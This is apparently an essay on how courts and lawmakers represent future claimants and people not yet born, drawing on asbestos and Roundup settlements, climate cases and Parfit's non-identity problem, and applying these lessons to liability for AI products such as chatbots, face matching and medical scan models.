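The Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the best example. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's face-matching system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as shoplifters or troublemakers, and that staff had followed people, searched them and called the police. In 2023 the company agreed to stop using face recognition for security for five years, and to delete the pictures it had collected and any models built from them. This protected future Rite Aid customers, whether or not their pictures were on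 file, but did not stop other shops from using similar systems.

A fund for oversight could benefit every customer of the photograph model. The $20 million for people the developer can't contact would pay for independent testing at $1 million a year for 20 years. The grants in the Location History case are the nearest precedent, but they paid for research, education and advocacy, and gave the recipients no right to inspect Google's systems. Testers would need a court order to get access to the model. The developer should also have no seat on their board, whereas Facebook had a board seat in Lane.

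Whatever the court orders, someone should decide what to keep before the developer deletes anything. An independent custodian could store a digital fingerprint of each image file instead of the image, so that photographers could later prove the developer had copied their pictures. This would not help the strangers in the pictures, who don't have the files and may not want anyone to keep a searchable record of their faces.

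## People whose injury has not yet appeared

Payments and deletion orders address what has already happened to a group's members. A future claimant is someone who has already been exposed to a cause of harm but whose injury has not yet appeared. A builder who breathed in asbestos dust in 1965 and fell ill in 2000 was a future claimant for 35 years.

Companies want to settle with such people early, because lenders and investors dislike a liability that may grow for decades. The builder might want a settlement too, since the company could be bankrupt by the time he falls ill. But somebody has to agree to the terms while he is still healthy and probably not paying attention.

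### Why a letter may not help

Notice may not help future claimants even when it reaches them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997), the leading case on the subject, gives several reasons. People may not know that they were exposed to asbestos or how ill it could make them. Even those who understand the notice may be unable to decide whether to stay in the class, because the right choice depends on whether they will get a disease and which one. The class also included workers' relatives, and nobody can notify a person whom a worker has yet to marry.

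Ignoring the letter can be sensible. Suppose a healthy person has a 1 percent chance of getting an illness for which a settlement would pay $40,000. The settlement is worth about $400 to them today, so they have little reason to study a long legal document. But if they get the illness, they may have given up a lawsuit worth far more than $40,000.

Casimir Balonis worked with asbestos in the late 1940s. In May 1994 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a deadly cancer that asbestos causes. By then the three-month period for leaving the Amchem class had ended. He and his wife sued in Maryland anyway and faced contempt charges for violating a federal judge's order against separate lawsuits. He died in October 1996, eight months before the Supreme Court ruled that the class should not have been certified.

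Mullane excused not tracing people with remote future interests, but that reasoning hardly applies to someone who may lose the right to sue over a fatal cancer.

### Amchem v. Windsor

Asbestos diseases can take up to 40 years to develop. In 1991 a committee of federal judges reported that the courts could not cope with the resulting lawsuits, and that legal and other costs were nearly twice the victims' compensation. The committee asked Congress to create a national scheme, but Congress did not act.

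Twenty former manufacturers then tried to build one through a settlement. They negotiated with lawyers who already had thousands of sick clients, and made clear they would resist settling those clients' cases without "some kind of protection for the future". The lawyers were therefore bargaining for future claimants who had never hired them. The companies settled the existing clients' cases separately, in one agreement for more than $200 million. On 15 January 1993 the two sides filed a complaint, an answer, a finished settlement and a request to certify the class together.

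The class covered people who had not yet sued and who had been exposed to the companies' asbestos through their own job or that of someone in their household. Nine people and their families represented a class that may have had millions of members. More than half of the nine reported an existing illness in the family, and the others had only been exposed.

Under the settlement, people with mesothelioma would get between $20,000 and $200,000, with more for a few extraordinary cases. The amounts would not rise with inflation, and the companies would pay only a limited number of people with each disease each year. Healthy members would get nothing for medical check-ups or for the fear of falling ill, although they could claim if they later developed a listed disease. Only a few people a year could reject the companies' offer and sue. The companies could withdraw after ten years, but most members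 would be bound forever. In return, the companies would give up several defences, including the argument that a claim came too late.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the class for two reasons. First, its members had too little in common. They had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, some smoked, and the law varied between states. Second, the people already ill and the people merely exposed wanted different things from the same negotiation. A patient with mesothelioma needs a large payment now, while a healthy worker needs a fund that will last thirty years, keep up with inflation and take account of new medical research. A representative who is already ill would rationally trade all those protections for a larger payment.

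The trial judge had seen no conflict because he thought the representatives might develop any of the diseases themselves, which gave them reason to seek higher payments for all of them. That is a fair point about the healthy representatives, but a sick one could still give up inflation protection. The companies had enough money to pay every claim under the settlement, but the Court did not think this removed the conflict, because the settlement itself limited what they would have to pay. It found "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation". Separate subclasses, each with its own representatives, would have been the obvious first step.

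The justices doubted that anyone could ever give proper notice to "legions so unselfconscious and amorphous", but they did not decide whether the notice was adequate.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Stevens, dissented in part. He thought the majority underestimated how badly people needed a settlement. Between 13 and 21 million workers had been exposed to asbestos on the job, and some of the sickest had received little or nothing. Only 39 cents of each dollar spent on asbestos litigation reached the victims. The settlement would have paid an estimated $1.3 billion to perhaps 100,000 people in its first ten years. These figures strongly support a compensation scheme, which the majority agreed was a sensible idea, but they are a weaker argument for letting this group of lawyers decide how much of the money to leave for people who were still healthy.

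### Ortiz and the veterans who fell ill too late

Two years later, in Ortiz v. Fibreboard (1999), the Supreme Court rejected another asbestos settlement. This one gave class members no right to leave. The lawyers justified that by arguing that everyone had to share a limited fund. The fund was $1.535 billion, nearly all of it from the insurers of Fibreboard, a building materials company. Fibreboard contributed $500,000 and would have kept almost all of its net worth of about $235 million.

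The Court held that people can be forced to share a limited fund only if there is good evidence of the limit, the whole fund goes to the claimants, and the claimants are treated fairly among themselves. The parties had simply agreed on the size of this fund. The class also included both present and future claimants, and the Court said that after Amchem such a class plainly needed subclasses with separate lawyers.

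Amchem and Ortiz both stopped a settlement before it took effect. Stephenson v. Dow Chemical (2001) concerned one that had been in force for years. In 1984, the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, settled with a class of veterans for $180 million. The fund paid for deaths and disabilities that occurred by the end of 1994. Joe Isaacson was diagnosed with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in 1996, and Daniel Stephenson with multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, in 1998. The settlement had ended their claims against the manufacturers, but they fell ill too late to be paid from the fund.

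In an opinion by Judge Parker, the federal appeals court in New York considered what Amchem and Ortiz meant for a class action that had already been settled. The court held that nobody had adequately represented the two men in 1984, so the settlement did not bind them. In 1993, the same court had reached the opposite result for veterans who fell ill after the settlement but while the fund was still paying.

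A company that pays $180 million to end litigation will object if people can sue it again 15 years later. The advocacy group Trial Lawyers for Public Justice told the Supreme Court that allowing new suits was not unfair to the manufacturers, and that future claimants had not received adequate notice in 1984. The justices split evenly in 2003, which left the lower court's ruling in place in Stephenson's case but set no national precedent. They sent Isaacson's case back over a separate question about which court should hear it.

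Both men lost in 2008, when the appeals court held that the manufacturers were protected because they had made Agent Orange to the government's specifications. Stephenson gives future claimants a way back into court, but this helps them only if they still have a claim that can succeed.

### Bankruptcy and the future claims representative

Bankruptcy offers another way to deal with future claimants. In 1994 Congress added section 524(g) to the Bankruptcy Code for companies facing asbestos claims. The company puts money and usually shares into a trust. A court order then sends all asbestos claims against the company to the trust, including those from people who have not yet fallen ill. The company continues operating free of these claims.

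The law requires at least 75 percent of the present claimants who vote to support the plan. The court must appoint a future claims representative to protect people who may claim later. The trust must also use methods, such as regularly updated forecasts, that give reasonable assurance that it will treat similar present and future claims in substantially the same manner.

Future claimants have no vote, so their representative is their main protection during the negotiations. But the bankrupt company usually proposes the candidate, and the same few lawyers do this work repeatedly, so a lawyer who hopes to be appointed again has some reason to accommodate the company.

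In re Imerys Talc America (2022) concerned who could represent future claimants in a bankruptcy. Imerys, a talc producer facing claims that its talc contained asbestos, proposed the lawyer James Patton. Some of its insurers objected because Patton's firm also represented insurers in a separate asbestos dispute. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld his appointment. It held that, besides having no financial stake in the bankruptcy, a representative must be independent of the company and the other parties, owe undivided loyalty to future claimants and be able to argue effectively for them. The court compared the role to that of a guardian ad litem, a person appointed for a single case to protect someone who cannot appear for themselves.

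The standard is good, but it would do more if someone other than the company chose the candidates. It also can't help the representative predict how many people will fall ill, which is the hardest part of the job.

### How the Manville trust ran short

Congress modelled section 524(g) on the trust set up for Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos manufacturer. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while still profitable, because it expected asbestos claims to overwhelm it. The court appointed a lawyer, Leon Silverman, to represent future claimants, and the trust began paying claims in 1988.

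Forecasters had expected between 83,000 and 100,000 claims over the trust's life. More than 150,000 arrived within a few years, and by the mid-2000s the total had passed 600,000. The trust initially paid each claim in full, in order of arrival, and had nearly run out of cash by 1990. It stopped most payments while the courts worked out a new plan.

The federal appeals court in New York rejected the first version of that plan in 1992 because it put groups with opposing interests into a single class. In Amchem, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the ruling's requirement that representatives understand that "their role is to represent solely the members of their respective subgroups".

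Under the plan that finally took effect in 1995, the trust paid 10 percent of each claim's value. It cut this to 5 percent in 2001, later raised it to 7.5 percent, and then lowered it again to roughly 5 percent. Someone with a claim worth $100,000 could have received all of it in 1989, $10,000 in 1996 and $5,000 in 2002. The people who fell ill last received the smallest share of their claims, even though they had been represented from the start.

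In his Amchem opinion, Breyer cited an estimate that up to half of new asbestos claims came from people with little or no impairment. Money paid to them early was not available for people who developed mesothelioma later. A representative for future claimants therefore has to fight over the medical criteria for payment as well as the size of the fund.

### Dividing a fund when the forecast is wrong

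Suppose a trust has $100 million and each claim is worth $50,000. There are 1,000 present claimants, and the trust expects another 1,000 later, so it has exactly enough. But 4,000 later claimants appear instead. In the first row, the trust never adjusts. In the last row, it knew the correct number from the start. In the other rows, it discovers the mistake after paying the present claimants. The example ignores interest and inflation.

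| Payment rule | Each of the 1,000 present claimants | Each of the first 1,000 later claimants | Each of the last 3,000 later claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full until the money runs out | $50,000 | $50,000 | Nothing |
| Pay present claimants in full and split the rest | $50,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Pay half at first, then adjust | $25,000 | $18,750 | $18,750 |
| Know the true number from the start | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

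Manville began with the first rule. Paying half at first comes much closer to equal treatment, and it would have done little harm if the forecast had been right. The 1,000 later claimants would have received their full $50,000 each, and the remaining $25 million would have been enough to pay each present claimant the missing half.

Keeping the first payment low harms seriously ill people, who may die before the second payment. This is a valid objection, and it is why present claimants and people whose injury has not yet appeared need different advocates. An advocate for present claimants should ask for a higher first payment, and someone else should be responsible for refusing it.

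### Roundup: a four-year fund and a sixteen-year fund

The most ambitious recent attempts to settle with people who are not yet ill concern the weed killer Roundup. Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018, makes Roundup with the chemical glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer when used as directed. Bayer denies that Roundup causes cancer. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026) reports more than 125,000 plaintiffs since 2015 but only 24 trials that reached a verdict, 11 of which the plaintiffs won.

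Monsanto's first class-action settlement would have covered people who had used Roundup but did not yet have non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Its compensation fund would have run for about four years, but the disease often takes ten years or more to appear. Users would also have given up punitive damages. In May 2021 Judge Vince Chhabria, who oversees the federal Roundup cases, rejected the settlement. The *Brief in Support of Objections to Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2026), filed by opponents of a later settlement, reports that he called it "clearly unreasonable" for people who might fall ill in future.

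The second attempt went to a state court in St. Louis in February 2026. Monsanto would pay up to $7.25 billion over 17 to 21 years. The terms suggest that its lawyers had studied Amchem closely.

| | Amchem settlement (1993) | Roundup settlement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subclass for people not yet ill | No | Yes |
| Time to leave at the start | Three months | Three months |
| Inflation | No adjustment | Up to 2.5 percent a year from the fifth year of payments |
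| Leaving after diagnosis | A few people a year, without punitive damages | Later patients who reject an award after a review, without punitive damages |
| People who never fall ill during the programme | Still bound | Get all their rights back |

Subclass 1 consists of people diagnosed by 4 March 2026, and Subclass 2 of everyone else who had been exposed by 17 February. Each has its own lawyers. Joseph Rice, one of the three lawyers for the undivided class in Amchem, is now one of the four for Subclass 1. The separation is incomplete because the agreement also names all six subclass lawyers as lawyers for the whole class.

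Average awards range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on the patient's age, whether the cancer grows quickly, and whether the patient used Roundup at work or at home. According to the settlement website's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme covers diagnoses made before the sixteenth annual payment. The first payment is due a year after the settlement becomes final, once any appeals are over, so the programme would run until about 2043 at the earliest.

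The inflation adjustment is an improvement on Amchem, but it may not keep up with prices. If prices rise by 3 percent a year and a $40,000 award gets the largest possible increase each time, a patient paid in the sixteenth year would receive about $53,800, worth roughly $33,500 in today's money. Without any adjustment, the award would be worth about $25,000.

### What happens to a Roundup user who never hears of the deal

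The class definition is meant to avoid the notice problem in Amchem. It covers people who applied or bought Roundup, took part in or saw its use, or otherwise had reason to know that they were exposed. It excludes people who only watched someone spray something and had no reason to know that it was weed killer. The agreement also includes a form for a short annual notice, which gives people several chances to hear about the programme, including after they fall ill.

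Later notices are a sensible idea, since someone with lymphoma has much more reason to read one than a healthy gardener does, but they can only give instructions for claiming. The most important notice came first. An announcement on PR Newswire gave people until 4 June 2026 to ask to be excluded, and nobody in Subclass 2 who missed that date can get punitive damages for a lymphoma diagnosed during the programme.

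A patient who still doesn't hear about the programme gets nothing and loses the right to sue. Most patients have six years from diagnosis to claim, but they must also claim before the sixteenth annual payment. Someone diagnosed a month before that payment has about a month to file, while someone diagnosed a month after it keeps every right, including the right to seek punitive damages. An easy way to soften this would be to give everyone at least a year or two after diagnosis.

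The exit right also has conditions, and using it can leave less money for other claimants. A later patient who dislikes an award must ask for a review and apply for extra money for special circumstances before rejecting it. If more than 500 people reject their awards, Monsanto can reduce its payments to the fund when they sue. The reduction is 1.25 times the rejected award, rising to 3.75 times if the lawsuit gets within 90 days of trial. Rejecting a $40,000 award could therefore take $150,000 out of the fund, leaving $110,000 less for everyone else than if the patient had accepted it.

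### The objections and the approval

Lawyers filed the *Brief in Support of Objections* for 47 class members and more than a thousand people who were trying to opt out of the Roundup settlement. It criticized the 23-page notice for advertising payments of up to $165,000 when most claimants had used Roundup at home and would get far less. It also objected that lawyers could share in the fees only if they recommended the settlement and had no more than 25 clients who opted out. The objectors' lawyers estimated that at least 60 percent of their own clients were opting out.

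These lawyers had an interest in keeping their clients, so the 60 percent is not a neutral measure of opinion. But it suggests how much difference an adviser can make. Those clients already had cancer and a lawyer. Most healthy Roundup users had no lawyer, and *Brief in Support of Objections to Proposed Class Action Settlement* itself concentrated on people already diagnosed. In a footnote, it described future patients' loss of punitive damages as perhaps the biggest concession to Monsanto.

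Keller Postman, another law firm, complained in its *Objections to Class Action Settlement Agreement and Preliminary Approval Order* (2026) that the deal would bind millions of children and people not yet conceived. The deal covers only exposure before February 2026, so the people not yet conceived would presumably be relatives of those exposed, such as the future child of a gardener who later falls ill.

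At a hearing in September, the lawyer Gerson Smoger called the deal the "scariest, worst future settlement that's ever been contemplated". He objected that it bound future patients for decades while Roundup stayed on the market. Bayer has removed glyphosate from new versions for home use, but farmers still spray it. The release covers anything connected to Roundup and a member's lymphoma, so it seems to reach a farmer who sprayed once in 2025 and then every summer until 2040. If so, it partly shares the problem with the soup company's release for its next bad batch.

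*Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that Judge Timothy Boyer gave the deal final approval on 20 November 2026. He found the average payments "fair and adequate" and saw a risk that Bayer would file for bankruptcy protection without the settlement. The deal includes $600 million for the lawyers. On 1 December, *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval* (Martin, 2026) noted that opponents could still appeal, so the sixteen years had not yet begun.

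A US Supreme Court ruling in June, between the opt-out deadline and the approval, made the deal look better. The court held in Monsanto v. Durnell that federal law blocks state-law claims that Monsanto should have warned users about cancer. According to Goldfarb, in *What Durnell Ruling Means For Mo. Roundup Settlement*, most of the claims in the class action had rested on that theory. The objectors had pointed out that other claims, such as defective design, could survive. But in October, in the first Roundup verdict since the ruling, a Missouri jury rejected claims of defective design, negligence and fraud.

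A future patient who stayed in the class through inattention may therefore have been lucky. That doesn't make the process fair, since the Court ruled three weeks after the deadline for leaving the class and could have ruled the other way. The ruling also shows why a settlement can be worth having for people who will fall ill later, because the law can change against them before they are ill and able to sue.

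### Chatbots, face matching and missed tumours

The best-known settlements over injuries from AI products have not tried to represent people whose injury has not yet appeared. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle lawsuits by families in several states over harm to their children, including suicides. The terms were not made public. The lawsuits were individual cases, so the agreements could end those families' claims but not the claims of a teenager harmed later.

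If chatbot cases multiply, companies will probably look for a broader settlement, but asbestos would be an awkward model. By about 1975, all 20 companies in Amchem had stopped making asbestos products, so the group of people they had exposed was more or less complete when they settled in 1993. A chatbot or face-matching model usually stays on sale, so the group can keep growing. Someone whom a shop first scans in 2028 is not a future claimant in 2026, because nothing has happened to them yet, and releasing their claim then would license future conduct.

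A settlement could set a cut-off date, as the Roundup deal did, but many people could not tell which side of it they were on. A shopper may have walked past dozens of face-matching cameras without noticing. Chatbot companies may keep dated records of conversations, whereas most asbestos workers had no comparable record of their exposure. Even so, those records may not establish which of several hundred conversations caused the injury, or whether the chatbot caused it at all.

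Forecasting would also be harder because an AI model can change every few months. The Manville forecasters were wrong by a factor of six or more even though asbestos fibres in a lung don't change. Suppose a face-matching model leads to one wrongful accusation in every 100,000 searches, and shops run 10 million searches a year, resulting in 100 wrongful accusations. If an update halves the error rate but shops start running four times as many searches, there will be 200 a year. A trust that had accounted only for the lower error rate would have expected 50.

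The injuries also vary too much for one payment scale. The Roundup programme has nine payment levels for a single type of cancer. A wrongful match might lead to a brief embarrassment at a shop door or a month in jail. A chatbot might encourage a teenager's suicide, worsen an adult's delusions or give someone dangerous medical advice. No common diagnosis would show that a person qualifies, and each of these harms has other possible causes.

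The comparison works much better for AI that reads medical scans. Suppose a faulty version missed early tumours at certain hospitals between March and June. The hospitals know who was scanned, when and with which version. The group is complete, and although the injury may take years to appear, doctors can check for it. Those patients are future claimants much like the asbestos workers, except that the hospitals can write to them and offer another scan. A settlement that paid for new scans immediately would be far more useful than one that waited for the cancers to appear.

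For most other AI products, it is better to leave later victims out of the release. The Bartz settlement did this for authors by preserving their claims over a model's outputs. The main argument against leaving them out is that the developer may no longer exist when they are harmed, which would make their right to sue it worthless. A young AI company could easily fail within sixteen years, the length of the Roundup programme.

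If a court does allow a settlement to cover later victims, it should appoint their representative before anyone discusses money, using the Imerys standard and without asking the developer for candidates. The release should name the model versions and dates it covers. People should be able to decide after they are injured whether to leave the settlement, and their leaving should not take extra money from those who stay.

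A developer can set money aside for future injuries without asking anyone to give up a claim. It has little reason to offer this in a settlement, because it would be paying and could still be sued. A legislature could require the fund as a condition of selling the product, much as American law requires the operators of nuclear power plants to carry insurance for future accidents.

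## People not yet born

A healthy worker who has breathed in asbestos dust may one day have a claim, and a court can appoint a future claims representative to protect it. A girl who will be born in 2040 is in a weaker position. She has no claim today because she does not exist, and nobody can say how many people like her there will be. She may also exist only because of the decision that harms her, since any decision with wide enough effects changes who meets whom and when they have children.

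Few legal systems give people not yet born a representative when a government or company makes a decision about AI. The law represents them mainly in matters of family property, where judges have long been willing to bind them.

### The living heir with the same interest

Suppose a woman leaves a farm in trust. Her daughter receives the rent for life, and the farm then goes to the daughter's children, including any born later. The trustee cannot wait for the last child to be born before selling a field, so someone must be able to agree to the sale on behalf of the unborn children.

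The Code of Virginia's *Representation by person having substantially identical interest* follows a model law called the Uniform Trust Code. It allows an unborn person to be "represented by and bound by another having a substantially identical interest" if nobody else already represents them and the two have no conflict of interest on the question at issue. The same rule covers people whom nobody can identify or find with reasonable effort. A neighbouring section lets parents bind an unborn child who has no guardian. If nobody else represents the child under that section, a grandparent or more distant ancestor can.

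The test applies to one question at a time. Suppose the farm is worth $600,000 and the daughter has one child, Ben. If the trustee wants to sell the farm, Ben can represent any future brothers and sisters, because they would all want the highest price. But suppose the trustee proposes to end the trust now and give Ben everything. If the daughter later has three more children, each of the four would have received $150,000 had the trust continued, so Ben gains $450,000 by leaving the others out. He cannot represent them on that question. A court would probably appoint a guardian ad litem, as the New York court did for the missing beneficiaries in Mullane.

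Representing unborn children works for property because the woman who set up the trust has already decided what they should get. Their representative only has to protect a sum of money, and a larger sum is better. The family is small, and selling a field rarely determines who is born into the family. By contrast, no document gives later generations a share in a face-matching model, and they may disagree about whether they want the model.

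The Uniform Trust Code also lets a court-appointed representative consider the general benefit to living relatives. This is reasonable for trusts, because a child probably gains from having solvent parents. The rule would work badly in technology policy, where it would justify nearly anything because almost every decision benefits someone alive.

The same-interest rule is more useful for AI than it first appears. If the photograph model will be on sale for ten years, a living two-year-old and a child born next year have almost the same interest in not being wrongly matched, so an advocate for the toddler could represent both on that question. Their interests would differ over effects that last beyond the toddler's lifetime, or if the developer offered living children something that later ones would not get.

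### Oposa v. Factoran

Environmental lawsuits have tested whether living people can sue on behalf of much later generations. Koessler and Araújo (2021), in *A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations*, counted 70 constitutions that mention future generations, almost a third of those in force. Most do so in connection with a state's duty to protect the environment, but stating that duty in a constitution does not necessarily allow anyone to enforce it in court.

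In Oposa v. Factoran (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children, represented by their parents, to sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for the generations to come. The children had asked for an order cancelling all of the country's logging licences. The court based its ruling on an "intergenerational responsibility" connected with the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

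The Supreme Court reinstated the children's case, which a lower court had dismissed, but it did not cancel the licences. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan called the ruling a Pyrrhic victory and found that the plaintiffs did not pursue the case afterwards. He also argued that the court had no need to bring in the unborn, because the children had a claim of their own.

Marvic Leonen, a justice of the same court, criticised Oposa in 2014 in a separate opinion in a case about an American warship that ran aground on a reef. He warned that a badly argued case could prevent later generations from arguing it better. Leonen would allow such suits only where there is a clear legal basis, an existing right, an emergency, and no possibility of opposing interests among the people represented, including the unborn. The last condition closely resembles the rule for trusts, and I doubt many disputes about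 AI would meet it.

### Neubauer and the freedom of people alive in 2031

Germany's Constitutional Court protected the future without letting anyone sue on behalf of the unborn. Young people, including the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 but left most details for later years to the government.

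According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the judges rejected most of the complaints but found a violation in how the law spread the effort of cutting emissions over time. They did not find that the state was failing to protect the complainants from climate change itself. If a country can emit 100 more units of carbon dioxide and uses 90 of them by 2030, only ten remain for everyone afterwards. Nearly everything people do still causes emissions, so the restrictions after 2030 could be drastic. Because emissions are irreversible, the law was already limiting the complainants' later freedom. The court gave the legislature until 31 December 2022 to set out in more detail how Germany would reduce emissions after 2030.

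The complainants could sue even though the restrictions would affect practically everyone in Germany. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court, the state has a duty to protect future generations, but nobody can bring a complaint in the name of people not yet born, because they hold no fundamental rights in the present. Two environmental associations that described themselves as "advocates of nature" had no standing either. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties and Intergenerational Equity* therefore describes the duty the court invented as one to respect the future rights of living generations. Later generations benefit as far as they want the same thing as today's teenagers, much as Ben's unborn siblings benefit from his haggling over the field.

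The legislature responded within months by raising the 2030 target to 65 percent and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* describes a new lawsuit in which Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, including Neubauer, argue that the government has since undone some of this work.

The German reasoning applies to AI only where a decision is hard to reverse. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it later. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and no later parliament can recall every copy.

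### KlimaSeniorinnen and Juliana

In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights took almost the opposite approach to associations. Four older Swiss women and an association of older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the court admitted the association's complaint about the threat to its members' health and well-being, but not the four women's individual complaints.

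To bring such a case, an association must be lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there. It must be dedicated to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, including against climate change. It must also be genuinely qualified to represent them, which the judges assess from factors such as its membership, its activities and how openly it is run. It does not have to show that any of those people could have sued alone. The four women had to show an especially high level of personal harm or risk, and they did not.

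The European Court of Human Rights found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, and unanimously that it had denied the association access to a court (*Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, 2024). Among other failings, Switzerland had not set a figure for how much greenhouse gas it could still emit. The judges did not set one either, and left Switzerland to choose its measures under the supervision of a committee of European governments.

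*Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) contrasts the high threshold for the women with the mostly formal criteria for their association. It is strange that an eighty-year-old in a heatwave cannot sue although her association can. But the criteria for associations are the useful part for representing people who cannot appear at all.

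The European Court of Human Rights did not make the unborn parties, stating that the legal duties extend to people currently alive. But it also observed that later generations will probably carry a growing burden and cannot take part in today's decisions. The court saw the resulting risk that short-term interests will prevail as a further reason for judges to review those decisions.

In the United States, lawyers have listed people not yet born as a plaintiff. The plaintiffs in *Juliana v. United States* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 2020) were 21 young people, an environmental organisation and "Future Generations", whose guardian was the climate scientist James Hansen. They asked for an order requiring the federal government to draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions.

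The appeals judges accepted that the plaintiffs had suffered concrete injuries, and that there was enough evidence for a trial on whether federal policies were a substantial factor in causing them. But two of the three judges held that a court could not design or supervise the plan the plaintiffs sought, and "reluctantly" ordered the case dismissed. Judge Staton dissented, arguing that the Constitution does not tolerate the country's wilful destruction. The judges relied on injuries to living plaintiffs, such as property damage and worsening illnesses, so Hansen's appointment did not settle whether the unborn can have standing.

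The plaintiffs tried again, asking only for a declaration. The appeals court ordered that version dismissed in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. Young people challenging the Trump administration's energy policies have also lost (Ambarian, 2026, *Federal appeals court denies request to revive youth climate lawsuit*; Clark, 2026, *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*).

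### The argument for trustees

The Juliana judges told the plaintiffs to take their case to politicians and voters, but people not yet born cannot vote. Political philosophers have therefore asked whether living people could act as trustees for them.

1. Decisions made today will foreseeably affect the basic interests of people who will live later.
2. Anyone with that much power over other people should have to take their interests into account and answer for how they use the power.
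3. People not yet born can neither choose who makes the decision nor hold that person to account.
4. Living people know enough about some of their interests to protect them.
5. Living people can also check the decision-makers on their behalf.
6. So a trustee can legitimately represent the unborn, at least where those known interests are at stake.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. The third explains why nobody who speaks for the unborn can pass Pitkin's tests of authorisation and accountability. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth and fifth.

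The political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a modest version of the fourth in a 2010 article on "democratic trusteeship". He argues that democracies favour the living because only the living vote. He asks today's citizens to look after the democratic process so that later citizens have real control over their own collective decisions, rather than to guess what those citizens will want. A trustee who took this view of the photograph model would care more about whether a parliament in 2050 could still get rid of face search than about whether face search is good or bad. If police forces had by then dismissed everyone who knew how to investigate without it, the parliament could legally ban it but would find that hard to do in practice.

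Jennifer Rubenstein's idea of surrogate accountability, from a 2007 article, supports the fifth premise. Holding someone to account involves setting standards, finding out whether the person met them and imposing a penalty if not. When the people affected are too weak to do this, a third party can take over one or more of the steps. For instance, a newspaper might expose an aid agency's failures, and donors might then withdraw their money.

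Rubenstein considers this a second-best arrangement and is mainly concerned with poor people facing powerful organisations. Those people already exist and may eventually be able to complain about a bad surrogate, whereas people not yet born will arrive too late to do so. The fifth premise is therefore true only in a weak sense, because a surrogate can check the developer, but someone else who is alive now must then check the surrogate.

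### Nobody knows what they will want

An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that tastes and values change. People in 2080 may be baffled that anyone minded being recognised by a camera, or horrified that anyone allowed it.

The usual reply is that a trustee does not need to know much. People in 2080 will almost certainly not want to go to jail for someone else's crime. They will want clean water and a government they can remove. This is convincing for such basic interests, but most disputes are about how much of one good thing to give up for another. A trustee who knows that people dislike both burglary and surveillance still does not know how many burglaries a face-matching system must prevent to be worth having.

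Thompson would leave that choice to them. I think this is right when postponing a decision does little harm. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, so a trustee who always recommends caution is not neutral. If a medical AI system would have saved a young woman's life, delaying it by five years may mean that her children are never born.

### Parfit's non-identity problem

Another objection is that nobody can owe anything to a person who does not exist. Presseportal's *Legal Scholar Shows That Legal Obligations to Protect Future Generations Already Exist* reports that the legal scholar Behrendt rejects this argument. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a simple example against it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If I leave broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, I have harmed that child, even though the child was born long after I left the glass there.

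Parfit also found a much harder problem. You grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A policy that changes where people live and work also changes when they have children and with whom, so after a century or two it will have produced an entirely different population. Suppose the people in that population have lives worth living, but worse than the lives of the people who would have existed without the policy. They cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. If an act can wrong people only by making them worse off, this policy has wronged none of them.

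The problem is especially awkward for a representative. A guardian for the particular people who will exist if the policy goes ahead would apparently have to support it, since they would never exist without it.

Parfit did not conclude that such policies are harmless, because he thought that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if they have worse lives, whoever they are. On that view, a trustee can speak for everyone who ends up in a certain position, such as "anyone a shop scans in 2050", whichever people those are. Other philosophers still require a victim but define harm differently. For them, an act harms people if it leaves them below some decent minimum, even if they would not otherwise have existed. A month in jail for someone else's theft would surely count as such a harm.

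Each reply has a drawback. If a trustee speaks for a position instead of a person, it is unclear whether anyone in particular has been represented. A decent minimum protects people from jail but still allows their lives to be much worse than they might have been.

Parfit's problem is smaller for AI products because developers keep making decisions about them after release. Suppose a girl born in 2030 owes her existence to the release of a model in 2026. She may have no complaint about the release. But if the developer does nothing after learning in 2031 that the model often misidentifies children, that later decision makes an existing person worse off. A duty to keep checking a model after its release therefore avoids most of the problem, though it does not help when the release cannot be undone.

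### Speaking for the future to win an argument today

Any side can claim the support of people not yet born, because they cannot contradict it. In arguments about AI, people who want to slow development say that later generations would bear the worst of a catastrophe, while people who want to speed it up say that later generations need the cures and wealth it would bring. Both may be sincere, but later generations cannot dismiss either as their representative. Even a well-qualified guardian may have a stake in the present dispute. In Juliana v. United States, James Hansen was guardian for both future generations and one of the living plaintiffs.

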